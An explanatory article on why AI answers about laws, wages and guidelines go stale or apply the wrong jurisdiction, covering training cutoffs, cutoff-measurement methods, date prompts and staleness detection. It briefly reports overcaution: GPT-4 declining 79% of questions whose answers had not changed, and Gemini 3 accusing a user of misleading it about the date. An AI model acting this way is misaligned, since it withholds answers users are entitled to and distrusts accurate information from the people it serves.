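# How AI models should handle knowledge that expires or varies by jurisdiction

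## Answers that depend on when and where the question is asked

The correct answer to many questions in law, medicine and finance depends on the date and the place. The legal minimum wage, the deadline for an appeal, the treatment recommended by a national guideline and the annual limit on pension contributions all differ between countries and change over time. People usually leave out the date and often the place when they ask, because both seem obvious to them. A local adviser would fill in these details without noticing, but a language model has to fill them in using text from all over the world, collected up to some past date. It can therefore give last year's figure or another country's, written as fluently as a correct answer.

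*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) examined existing datasets for testing question-answering systems. In NQ-Open, a dataset of real search queries, roughly 16.5% of the questions had answers that depended on context. The number of seasons of *American Horror Story* was nine in September 2017 and ten in September 2019. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria.

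### The answer as a function of date and place

Zhang and Choi define an answer relative to a context: a question has a given answer when someone asks it at a given time, or in a given country or city. They kept time and place apart for simplicity. Practical questions about rules usually need both at once, so the definition becomes

answer = f(question, date, jurisdiction)

where the jurisdiction is the country, state, city or professional body whose rules govern the user's case. Hold the question and the jurisdiction still, and the answer stays the same for a while and then jumps. The span from the date a rule takes effect to the date it stops applying is its validity period. A question that leaves out a date or place on which its answer depends is an underspecified question.

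"What is the minimum wage?" is a good example, because governments publish the values of the function. Here are the standard hourly rates for an adult in two neighbouring US states, and in one city inside one of them:

| Place of work | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| Washington State, where no higher local rate applies | $16.66 | $17.13 |
| Seattle, Washington | $20.76 | $21.30 |

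The Idaho figure is on the Idaho Department of Labor's website. Washington's figures come from the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Washington's minimum wage going up to $17.13 an hour in 2026* (2025), and Seattle's from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seattle's 2026 Minimum Wage* (2025). The same question therefore has five different correct answers across these three places and two years.

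Several governments can affect a single cell of that table. In 2026, Seattle was covered by a federal rate of $7.25, a state rate of $17.13 and a city rate of $21.30. A note in the State of Hawaii's *Minimum Wage, by State and for the District of Columbia* says that the higher of the federal and state rates applies. The same rule extends to Seattle's rate, so the function takes the maximum of the three. In Idaho, the function needs only the federal and state rates, because the Idaho Legislature has barred cities and counties from setting a higher minimum than the state's.

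The relevant date is often not today's date. Someone who asks in December 2026 whether a Seattle employer underpaid them a year earlier needs the 2025 minimum wage, $20.76. Courts routinely apply the law that was in force at an earlier date, but models do this badly. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models Chinese civil cases from before and after a change in the law. All nine scored above 70% where the new law governed and below 25% where the old law did.

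The jurisdiction that applies may differ from the user's location. Seattle's minimum wage ordinance covers work within the city limits, so a Seattle resident who works outside them cannot claim the city rate. The answer can also depend on other facts, such as age and time in the job. Idaho lets employers pay $4.25 an hour to new hires under 20 for their first 90 days. The question itself can include such facts.

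### How rules change, and who makes them

Some answers change on a schedule. Washington's law requires the state to recalculate its minimum wage every year, using the change in a consumer price index from one August to the next. The state announces the new wage on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January, so people know the date of each change years ahead but the amount only three months ahead. In Florida, people knew both the dates and the amounts in advance, because voters approved a six-year series of increases in 2020. The last increase, to $15, took effect on 30 September 2026, as Cowan reported in *Florida minimum wage reaches $15* (2026). Yearly changes are common well beyond wages. Zhang and Choi measured how long the previous answer to a changing question had lasted, and found that a large share had lasted about a year. Knowing the schedule helps even a system that lacks the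 new figure. If a rate changes every January, the system has good reason to distrust any figure it learned before the most recent January.

Between the announcement of a new minimum wage and its start date, the current and future rates are both published. In early December 2026, Washington's rate was still $17.13, but the wage page of the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries opened with the 2027 rate, $17.73, and listed the 2026 rate further down. *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seattle's 2027 Minimum Wage* (2026) had likewise already given that city's new rate, $22.14. A person or program that takes the newest number on the page gets a rate that no employer has to pay until January. This matters a good deal at the end of a year. In December 2026, for example, CBS News reported in *16 states and dozens of communities will raise their minimum wage* on increases due across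 the country in 2027.

A court can change the law in a single day, without advance notice, by overruling a standard that lawyers have relied on for decades or by staying a new rule, which means suspending it while a case continues. Government orders can be just as abrupt. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to a notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The suspension lasted less than three weeks. If a model's training data ended during that time, the data would describe a restriction that was gone before the model could be released.

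It is harder to assign a validity period to professional consensus, because it changes gradually. Doctors' views on when to treat a condition shift as trials accumulate. Specialist societies update their guidelines to reflect the new view every few years, but good practice can change before the next update. There may be no single day on which the old answer became wrong. A model can at most name the guideline and its edition, and mention if opinion has begun to change.

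Nations, states, provinces and cities also make overlapping rules, and the higher level often decides how much the lower one can regulate, as the contrast between Idaho and Washington shows. A state can also set different rules for its own parts. The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Minimum Wage Laws* lists three rates for Oregon (one for the Portland area, one for rural counties, one for everywhere else) and two for New York, where New York City and three nearby counties have a higher rate than the rest of the state. Advice can also differ between professional bodies in the same place. Two medical societies can publish different advice for the same patient in the same city, and their guidelines are usually influential but not legally binding.

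### Why a model's stored knowledge ends, and why it blends

Developers build a language model by training a neural network, which is in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights contain a great deal of information about the world, because such information helps to predict text. Further training on instructions and people's preferences turns the network into something that answers questions. A model's stored knowledge is the information it can give from its weights, without looking anything up.

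The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers could keep training a model on new text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why they rarely do: it can be impractical for large models, and it risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new material damages what the model had already learned. So the weights mostly stay the same until the next release.

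Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Washington State announced its $17.13 rate on 30 September 2025, so Opus 4.6 cannot have learned that figure in training and can at best give $16.66 unaided. Fable 5 cannot have learned $17.73. It may have learned $17.13, but this is uncertain because a developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends, and finding the actual end takes measurement. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* also describes models' knowledge as thin on anything rare, recent or niche, and a city's wage rate from last autumn is arguably all three.

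A model may not give the newest version of a rule it saw in training, because learning from a newer page does not overwrite what it learned from an older one. The training data may include a 2025 page that calls $16.66 the current rate and a 2026 page that gives $17.13, often with nothing to mark the older one as superseded, and both affect the model's weights. Pages may also omit the place they apply to, as when an Idaho employer's page about "the minimum wage" never mentions Idaho. Training does not organise these rules by effective date and jurisdiction. When a question specifies neither, the model tends to produce whatever its training text makes most probable, which can favour old rules with years of commentary behind them and countries that publish a lot.

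In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. For a question with a given date, they switched off every model whose slice ended after that date. This cut errors from using later knowledge by up to 15%, a modest gain, but the method doesn't help with facts newer than the last slice.

A model can mix up both times and places in a single answer. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood required intervention. The answer relied on outdated US workplace standards, which tolerate more lead. The European Union made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff, which the researchers estimate as October 2023. For a factory in Poland, the answer was wrong because it used another country's standards and because those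 standards were out of date, yet it expressed no doubt.

### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model with the question, so it can answer from them. The model's weights don't change. The notice about export controls works the same way, except that Anthropic supplies it in advance instead of searching for it. The events it describes came after the cutoff, and according to the notice, "Claude knows about them only from this notice".

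With retrieval, a model can in principle give a rule that took effect this morning, but in practice it can still fail in several ways. Zhang and Choi gave the retrieval systems of 2021 an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, and they were still about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed than on those whose answers had not. Current models are far more capable, but Pęzik and colleagues describe two failures that greater capability alone does not prevent. A system may not search because it does not recognise that a question is time-sensitive, or its search may return only part of the information it needs.

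In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (THE CITY, 2024). When Entrepreneur asked the bot for the city's minimum wage the following spring, it answered $15, although the minimum had been $16 since January. The bot also told users that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city took the bot down in February 2026. It is unclear whether the bot fetched the wrong pages or failed to use the right ones, but access to official pages wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

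Official pages can also be out of date or incomplete. The 1 July 2026 edition of the U.S. Department of Labor's minimum wage table lists Florida's rate as $14, which was correct until 30 September. The table also lists $17.13 for Washington but has no row for Seattle. A note at the bottom explains that the table omits local rates and refers readers to the state labor office. A model that retrieves the table but skips the note will give a Seattle worker a figure more than four dollars too low.

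### Stale, misplaced and invented answers

If that worker asks in December 2026 what the minimum wage is, the system could give several kinds of wrong answer. $20.76 is out of date, because a newer rate has replaced it. The system needs a more recent source and must check when that source's figure took effect. $17.13 is a current rate for the wrong place, so a more recent source wouldn't help. The system needs to learn from the user or the context that the job is in Seattle. $19.43 is an invented rate that neither the city, the state, nor Congress ever set. The system can catch this error by requiring a document that contains the figure, and should withhold the answer if there is none.

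Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, draw the same distinctions for legal answers, where people tend to call every error a "hallucination". They point out that checking whether a citation exists will catch invented rules but miss repealed and foreign ones, because those are real. They group rules that are "not yet effective" with obsolete ones, which seems right because the $22.14 answer and the $20.76 answer both need the same check of today's date against the validity period.

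A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on facts with known dates of change, such as who governs a state or coaches a team. One older model named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, a year after Josh Shapiro had taken over. Existing methods that look for signs of error or uncertainty scored between 0.49 and 0.56 at detecting which facts had changed since the training cutoff, where 0.5 is chance. This makes sense because the training data contained plenty of text supporting the old answer, and that text gave no reason to doubt it.

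To answer carefully, a system therefore has to follow these steps in order. It first notices that the answer may depend on date or place. It then determines which date and jurisdiction apply, and asks the user if it cannot tell. It looks for the rule only after that, preferably from the body that made it, because a search without a date and a place can return a real rule that does not apply to the user's case. It checks that the rule was in force on the relevant date, then gives the answer with a scope statement, a sentence that states the date and place for which the answer holds.

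## Establishing where a model's knowledge ends and what today's date is

To tell whether a stored answer may have expired, a deployer needs to know when the model's knowledge ends and what today's date is. The model is a poor source for both. Its developer usually publishes a cutoff, but that date can mean different things, and measured cutoffs often differ from it by months. The model has no clock, so unless someone supplies the date, it can only produce one that fits its training text.

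### What a developer's stated date means

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Claude Opus 4.6* lists a training cutoff of August 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025 for the model. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) defines the reliable cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The gap between the two dates can be longer than three months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of January 2025, although Anthropic trained it on web pages from as late as July 2025.

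Deployers can easily use the wrong cutoff date. Anthropic's help page gives only the month up to which each model "was trained on data", which is July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Transparency Hub gives February 2025 for both the same model's reliable knowledge and its web data. A deployer who checks only the help page would trust five months of knowledge that is probably patchy at best.

Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, mainly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A new tax rule might get a government notice and a few news stories in its first month. Accountants' guides, forum questions and court decisions follow over the next few years, and a model whose data ends after that first month has seen none of them. Ai2, which develops the open OLMo models, points out that web crawls also pick up many outdated pages. The training data for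 OLMo 2 runs to December 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the year appearing most often in that data in the phrase "In [year]" was 2008 for the first stage of the model's initial training and 2010 for the second.

### Asking the model

The obvious shortcut is to ask the model for its own cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues did this for the models in LLMLagBench and compared the replies with the developers' dates and with their own measurements, which look for the points where a model's knowledge of the news falls off. Here are some of the results:

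| Model (developer) | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured falls in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
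| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |

The three dates agree for GPT-4o, but this is unusual. More often the model's answer is too early, by about a year for Grok-4 and by two years for GPT-OSS-120B even if the measured date is the right one. A model can't inspect its training data, so its cutoff is a fact it may or may not have learned. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, was September 2021, and newer models may well have learned that date from the many transcripts in which ChatGPT gave it. Llama 4 Scout gives Meta's official date exactly, but that doesn't help much because its measured knowledge falls off five months earlier.

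### Perplexity on dated text

Researchers who can see the probabilities a model gives to each word can measure its knowledge without asking it anything. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | all the words before it) )

so a text has low perplexity if the model gave a high probability to each word that actually came next. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues applied this to successive dated versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles. The version with the lowest perplexity is the one the model knows best, and its date is the model's "effective cutoff" for that source.

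Effective cutoffs were often earlier than the dates developers gave. Pęzik and colleagues cite two reasons from the paper. New web crawls contain old material, and the software for removing duplicate text misses some of it, so older versions can outnumber newer ones. They also note that the method needs access to a model's probabilities, which limits it to open models.

The method has done poorly on newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared its estimates with the training cutoffs of 13 open models. The estimates were six months early for the five models with a 2020 cutoff, and between three and just over five years early for the other eight. The average error was 2.71 years. This counts against using perplexity to date a model's newest training data, but it counts less against *Dated Data*, which argued that a model can know an old version of a source far better than the latest one.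 For someone asking about rules, knowing which version the model knows best is arguably more useful than knowing the date of its newest training data.

### Questions about dated events

LLMLagBench needs only a model's answers, so it also works on models available only through an online service. Pęzik and colleagues grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by topic within each day, then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draft about 8,400 questions from them. The researchers checked them all by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. This standard allowed a question about the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive, but ruled out one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

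Each model answers all the questions, with an instruction to write "I don't know" when it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match or 2 for a full one. On a sample of 500 questions its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.81 with one annotator and 0.83 with the other.)

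If the scores are put in order of date, they should stay around one level and then drop once the questions pass the end of the training data. An algorithm called PELT finds the drops. It cuts the sequence into segments and chooses the cuts that minimise

total cost = spread of the scores within the segments + penalty × number of cuts

The penalty keeps the method from splitting the data at every random dip. Users don't have to specify the number of drops in advance, which is useful because many models have more than one. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that.

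Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops was trained in separate phases, with thorough data up to the earlier date and selective updates up to the later one. But eleven of their models, from nine developers, have the earlier of two drops in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies shared a training schedule. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or a web source that many developers relied on stopped being available. Grok-4 shows no drop that month, so harder questions are the less likely explanation. Sonnet 4's December 2024 drop is much clearer. It falls a month before the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic declared, and three months before March 2025, the end of the training data according to Anthropic's help page at the time, as one would expect if the data includes little from its final months.

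A drop can also occur because developers trained the model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data covered some of them. The researchers therefore counted refusals separately. Grok-4 declined 6.5% of questions before its drops and 77% afterwards. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions about events after its measured cutoff and attempted the rest, with an average score of 0.19 over the whole period. This pattern is worse for a deployer because most of the wrong answers come with no sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

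The benchmark's scores are somewhat noisy because a model can guess the winner of a tennis semi-final half the time, and the scoring model sometimes gives credit for a plausible wrong answer. A large drop in scores would still be visible. The benchmark's sources are a bigger limitation for questions about rules. All eleven news outlets behind the questions are British or American, and an average of ten outlets covered each story. A model's knowledge of Polish workplace limits or Seattle's wage ordinance may well end earlier than its knowledge of celebrity deaths. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions for individual countries, starting with Poland.

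### The verb-tense test

There is also a test that needs no questions about events at all. If a model has to continue the words "In 1960 there", the next word will almost always be "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it will usually be "will". Somewhere in between, the balance tips, and the year in which it tips is the present as far as the model's grammar is concerned. van Adrichem and colleagues call this the associative current year. It is the earliest year y in the tested range for which

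p(past tense | "In y there") < p(present or future tense | "In y there")

where "was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. These five words made up more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested.

The researchers ran the test on the same 13 models, all of them base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The associative year was 0.85 years from the training cutoff on average, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error to 0.75 years, but put one model's present in January 2029, five years too late. The test seems to work because verb tenses in the training text shift along with its dates. When OLMo 2 entered the second stage of its initial training, the larger version's associative year rose from 2022 to 2024. The year estimated by counting the verbs that follow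 "In [year] there" in the training data also rose, from 2020 to 2024.

An average error of ten months is impressive for a test that takes so little effort, but it is too large for rules that change every January. The test also needs the model's probabilities, and the largest of the 13 models tested had 20 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have. So the test is mainly useful to people who work with open models.

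### What year it is, according to the model

A deployer can measure the cutoff once for each model, but today's date has to be right in every conversation. Deployers usually put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. The tense study suggests this may only partly work.

van Adrichem and colleagues compared the associative year with what they call the declarative current year, the year that a model gives when a prompt asks for it outright. They used ten prompts, such as a request for a story about the current year, and averaged the results. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave inconsistent answers. The smaller one averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. Then came supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example conversations, and after it both versions gave 2023 every time.

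To find out where that 2023 came from, the researchers changed the years in the example conversations and repeated the fine-tuning. When they moved all the years forward by 200, the model gave the current year as 2223, but it still used verb tenses as if the present were 2022. In the larger version of the model, swapping the internal representation of one year for another reliably changed the tense of the next verb. The researchers found no comparable part of the network that controlled the stated year across differently worded prompts. The model appears to learn the two years at different stages of training and to store them separately.

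The researchers then tried the deployer's method, giving the smaller OLMo 2 the system prompt "The current year is" followed by one of 351 years between 1900 and 2250. In a version they had fine-tuned with lines like this, the declared year was correct in 94.6% of cases, but the associative year was correct in only 1.7% and stayed between 2019 and 2030. When the prompt gave the year as 2058, for example, the model declared 2058, but its verbs implied that the present was 2030. Editing the weights directly could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

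These results may not carry over to the models that most people use. The 94.6% and the 1.7% come from one model with a billion weights. When the researchers repeated the experiment on open models with up to 27 billion weights, the results varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B declared the correct year every time but got the tense right for only 53% of the years, while Gemma3-27B declared the correct year for 30% and got the tense right for 26%. The researchers did not test a leading commercial model. Most of the 351 years are also decades away from the present, whereas a deployer only needs to move a model forward by a year or so. Choosing the right tense is also a different task from answering a question about the law. Still, the study is a good reason to test more than whether a model can repeat the date it was given.

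### When a model rejects the date

Much larger models have also had trouble with the date. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. The model replied that it was 2024 and suggested that Karpathy was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. A web search corrected the error. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other people then described similar arguments with language models, some of them about who held political office.

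Supplying the date did not always help. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) is a newsletter writer's account of using the model to edit nonfiction about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in the reasoning it generated before answering, Gemini 3 treated that date as part of a "purely fictional scenario" and GPT-5 as nonexistent. Almost everything in the training data that mentioned late 2025 must have been a forecast or a story, so a prompt with that date looks like one too.

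The problem persisted in February 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that Gemini 3, asked who led the US Department of War, correctly named Pete Hegseth after a search, but in its reasoning described the search results as looking like "alternate reality or satire". The piece also reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable and that the main drawback was wasted time. In *Time craziness from the past*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user of the earlier Gemini 2.5 said that stating the date in the system instruction fixed the problem, and another said the model ignored it. These anecdotes concern one family of models and can't establish how common the problem is, but they show how retrieval could fail even when it finds the right page, because a model might dismiss the current rate as fictional if it is newer than anything in its training data.

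Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model would otherwise deny this, because of its knowledge cutoff and because it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line in April 2026 when it released Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

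The inauguration took place four months before Anthropic's reliable cutoff for Opus 4.6. Unless the line was left over from an older model's prompt, the model needed a reminder of one of the most widely reported events of the year. Such reminders are also hard to maintain, since each one covers a single fact and eventually goes out of date.

### A procedure for deployers

Suppose that in December 2026 a company runs an assistant for employers on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for this model and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the reliable and training dates, but the Hub's October summary of Opus 5.5 gives neither. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a related model, gives June 2026 for both. The company could proceed as follows:

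1. Treat June 2026 as the latest possible end of the model's knowledge and assume that coverage gets thin before then. The reliable date was three months before the end of the training data for Opus 4.6, and six months before it for Sonnet 4.5. A cautious first guess is therefore that the model's knowledge is solid until about December 2025.

2. Test that guess with web search turned off. Write a few dozen questions about rule changes in the places and fields that the assistant covers, spread over 2025 and 2026, and let the model answer "I don't know". The point where correct answers become rare is the cutoff to work with. Questions about changes after June 2026 are worth including, because they reveal how often the model guesses. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

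3. Insert the full date into every request automatically, from a server's clock. Say that it is the real date and that the model's training ended months earlier, so newer information in search results is to be expected.

4. Check that the model uses the date and doesn't just repeat it. Florida's minimum wage is a convenient test. The increase from $14 to $15 came after the cutoff, but the schedule dates from 2020, so the model has probably learned it. Ask for today's date and the current rate, again with search off. If the reply is December 2026 and $14, the date is not reaching the part of the answer that matters.

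5. Look up any rule that could have changed since the working cutoff. If that is December 2025, the assistant has a year to cover, twice as long as the June date suggests. Washington's rate for 2027, which the state announced after the model's training ended, is a clear case.

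## Recognising a question whose answer may have changed

Even when a deployer knows roughly where a model's knowledge ends and has given it today's date, the system still has to decide which questions to look up. Looking everything up takes time and money, and it doesn't always help. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts and let each decide when to search the web. A grading model rated three models' answers as more factual with search than without it. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for 825 of the prompts, and its answers to those were rated slightly less factual than its answers with search turned off (3.29 against 3.41 out of 5).

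### Sorting questions by how often their answers change

An early approach, in *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023), sorted the 600 questions of a test called FreshQA into four classes. The answer to a never-changing question almost never changes, a slow-changing one changes over several years ("How many vehicle models does Tesla offer?"), and a fast-changing one changes within a year or less (the latest winner of a board game prize). The fourth class contains questions with a false premise, such as how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse, when he had none. If he remarried, that question would move to the fast-changing class. The researchers also gave every question a date for its next review. For rules, this date is arguably more useful than the class, because it shows when to check again.

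One of their never-changing examples is whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* is in the public domain in the United States. It entered the public domain in 2023 and will stay there, but a model whose training data ended in 2022 would have learned the opposite answer. A model's stored answer can therefore be out of date even when the correct answer will no longer change.

In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sort questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". They also mark questions whose rate of change varies. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes daily during the Games and not at all between them. Gemma 3 did best of the six open models they tested, picking the right class for 52% of questions and the right class or a neighbouring one for 79%. Those figures somewhat understate the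 model's accuracy, because another model wrote the reference labels and human annotators agreed with only 76% of a sample of them.

Gemma did worse when the rate depended on circumstances. The researchers gave it the same question in two contexts that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first context and 45% in the second, but right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time (0.47 × 0.45). The model seems to keep one rate for a question regardless of context.

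### Classifiers of lasting questions

A system that only has to decide whether to look something up has the simpler task of predicting whether the answer will last. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people had put to an AI assistant and had linguists label each one "evergreen" or "mutable". The researchers added some synthetic evergreen questions, bringing the total to 4,757, and translated the set to cover seven languages. They then trained a small classifier, EG-E5, on part of it.

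On the remaining questions, EG-E5 had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.875 for the best of twelve general-purpose models, 0.807 for GPT-4.1 and 0.637 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds.) A small program that runs before the main model can therefore do this job well, at least for ordinary factual questions.

EG-E5 classified the answer to "How many works has Stephen King written?" as fixed, although he is still writing, and it often misjudged questions with superlatives such as "biggest" and "healthiest". Some questions can't be classified from their wording, because the answer depends on whether a person is still alive or what year it is. EG-E5 labelled a lasting answer changeable about twice as often as it labelled a changeable answer lasting. The first mistake is better for a deployer because it leads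 to an unnecessary search, whereas the second can produce a stale answer.

In 2025, commercial systems may already have been considering whether an answer could change when deciding whether to search the web. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions to GPT-4o and recorded when it searched. Its searches correlated strongly with whether the answer could change, at 0.66 using the linguists' labels and 0.77 using the classifier's predictions. No measure of a model's uncertainty had a correlation with the searches above 0.36.

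A label of this kind doesn't reflect how much time has passed. "Who governs Pennsylvania?" counts as changeable both one day and five years after a model's cutoff, but the stored answer is far more likely to be wrong after five years.

### The chance that an answer has changed

The simplest way to take time into account is to assume that a fact changes at a constant average rate of r times a year. Split a period of t years into n short stretches. The chance of getting through one stretch without a change is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). Therefore

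chance of at least one change = 1 − exp(−rt)

For a fact that changes every four years on average, r is 0.25. After six months, rt is 0.125 and the chance of a change is 1 − exp(−0.125), or about 12%. Here are some other values:

| Time elapsed | Changes every four years on average | Changes every year on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 22% |
| 6 months | 12% | 39% |
| 1 year | 22% | 63% |
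| 4 years | 63% | 98% |

A deployer can also calculate how long a stored answer stays usable. Suppose a fact changes every four years on average. If the system looks it up only once it is more likely than not to have changed, it will use the stored answer for about 2.8 years. If the system tolerates only a 5% risk that the answer is out of date, which seems more suitable for a legal deadline, it will use the stored answer for 75 days.

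The formula needs a rate for every fact, and most facts don't come with one. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to estimate how long a fact lasts from its wording. The model spreads its probability over thirteen durations, so the calculation doesn't have to assume a constant rate. The researchers then adjusted a question-answering system's confidence like this:

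adjusted confidence = original confidence × chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time since training

Zhang and Choi tested this on systems trained on answers from 2018 and questioned about 2021, by which time roughly half the answers had changed. In one experiment, the system fetched documents only when a change was at least 50% likely, which was the case for 46% of the questions. It got 20.5% right, slightly more than the 19.6% it got when it always fetched documents and the 17.4% when it never did, though all three scores are poor by today's standards. They also gave the questions to GPT-4, which declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed but also 79% of those whose answers had not, so its caution would not help a user much.

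### When the calendar decides

A constant rate is a reasonable model for events that can happen on any day, such as a football club sacking its coach, but it works badly for rules that change on fixed dates. Washington State's minimum wage changes once a year, so r is 1. Suppose a system's information dates from 15 December 2025 and someone asks for the wage 30 days later. The formula gives an 8% chance of a change, but the wage has certainly changed, having risen from $16.66 to $17.13 on 1 January. If the information instead dates from 2 January 2026 and the question comes on 30 December, the formula gives 63%, although the wage is still $17.13.

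With such rules, the length of the gap matters much less than whether a change date falls inside it. Many rules can also change unexpectedly, through a court decision or an emergency law, so a better estimate combines the two:

chance of change = 1 − exp(−rt) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here r covers only the unscheduled changes, and each p is the chance that the rule changed on one of the scheduled dates since the model's knowledge ended. For Washington's minimum wage, p is close to 1 every January. For a central bank's interest rate it is lower, because the bank often leaves the rate alone when it meets. If a bank changes its rate at three meetings in ten and has met twice since the model's knowledge ended, the chance of a change is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, before counting any emergency cuts.

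Zhang and Choi left facts that change at regular intervals to future work. Their method also measures time from the model's training date and ignores when a fact began, so it treats a governor in the last month of a term like one who has just taken office. A deployer in law or tax can avoid both problems by keeping a list of the dates when the rules its assistant covers will change. Governments publish many of these dates, and maintaining the list takes far less work than keeping the rules themselves up to date.

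### Why a confident answer can be stale

Looking up only the answers that the model seems unsure about would miss some that have changed, because the model's confidence comes from its training text, which gave no reason to doubt the old answers. If the prompt doesn't mention the date, the model gives $16.66 exactly the same probability on 31 December as on 1 January.

Pletenev and colleagues found only weak correlations, between 0.17 and 0.35, between how uncertain a model was and whether the answer could change. Elbadry and colleagues studied answers that named a former office-holder. They flagged answers with high entropy, which means that the model spread its probability over many possible next words, but this missed 55% of the outdated names. The model gave 31% of those names with more confidence than the typical correct answer. Asking the model several times and comparing the replies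 doesn't help either, because it gives the same outdated name each time.

### A staleness signal inside the model

The same study found a better signal inside the models. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on these numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to the probability that the fact has changed since the model's cutoff.

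The researchers built 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when people started and left their posts. The questions ask who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They gave the questions to six open models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and labelled a fact as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. They trained each probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because a question about 2025 is an obvious hint that the answer may be new, they used only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

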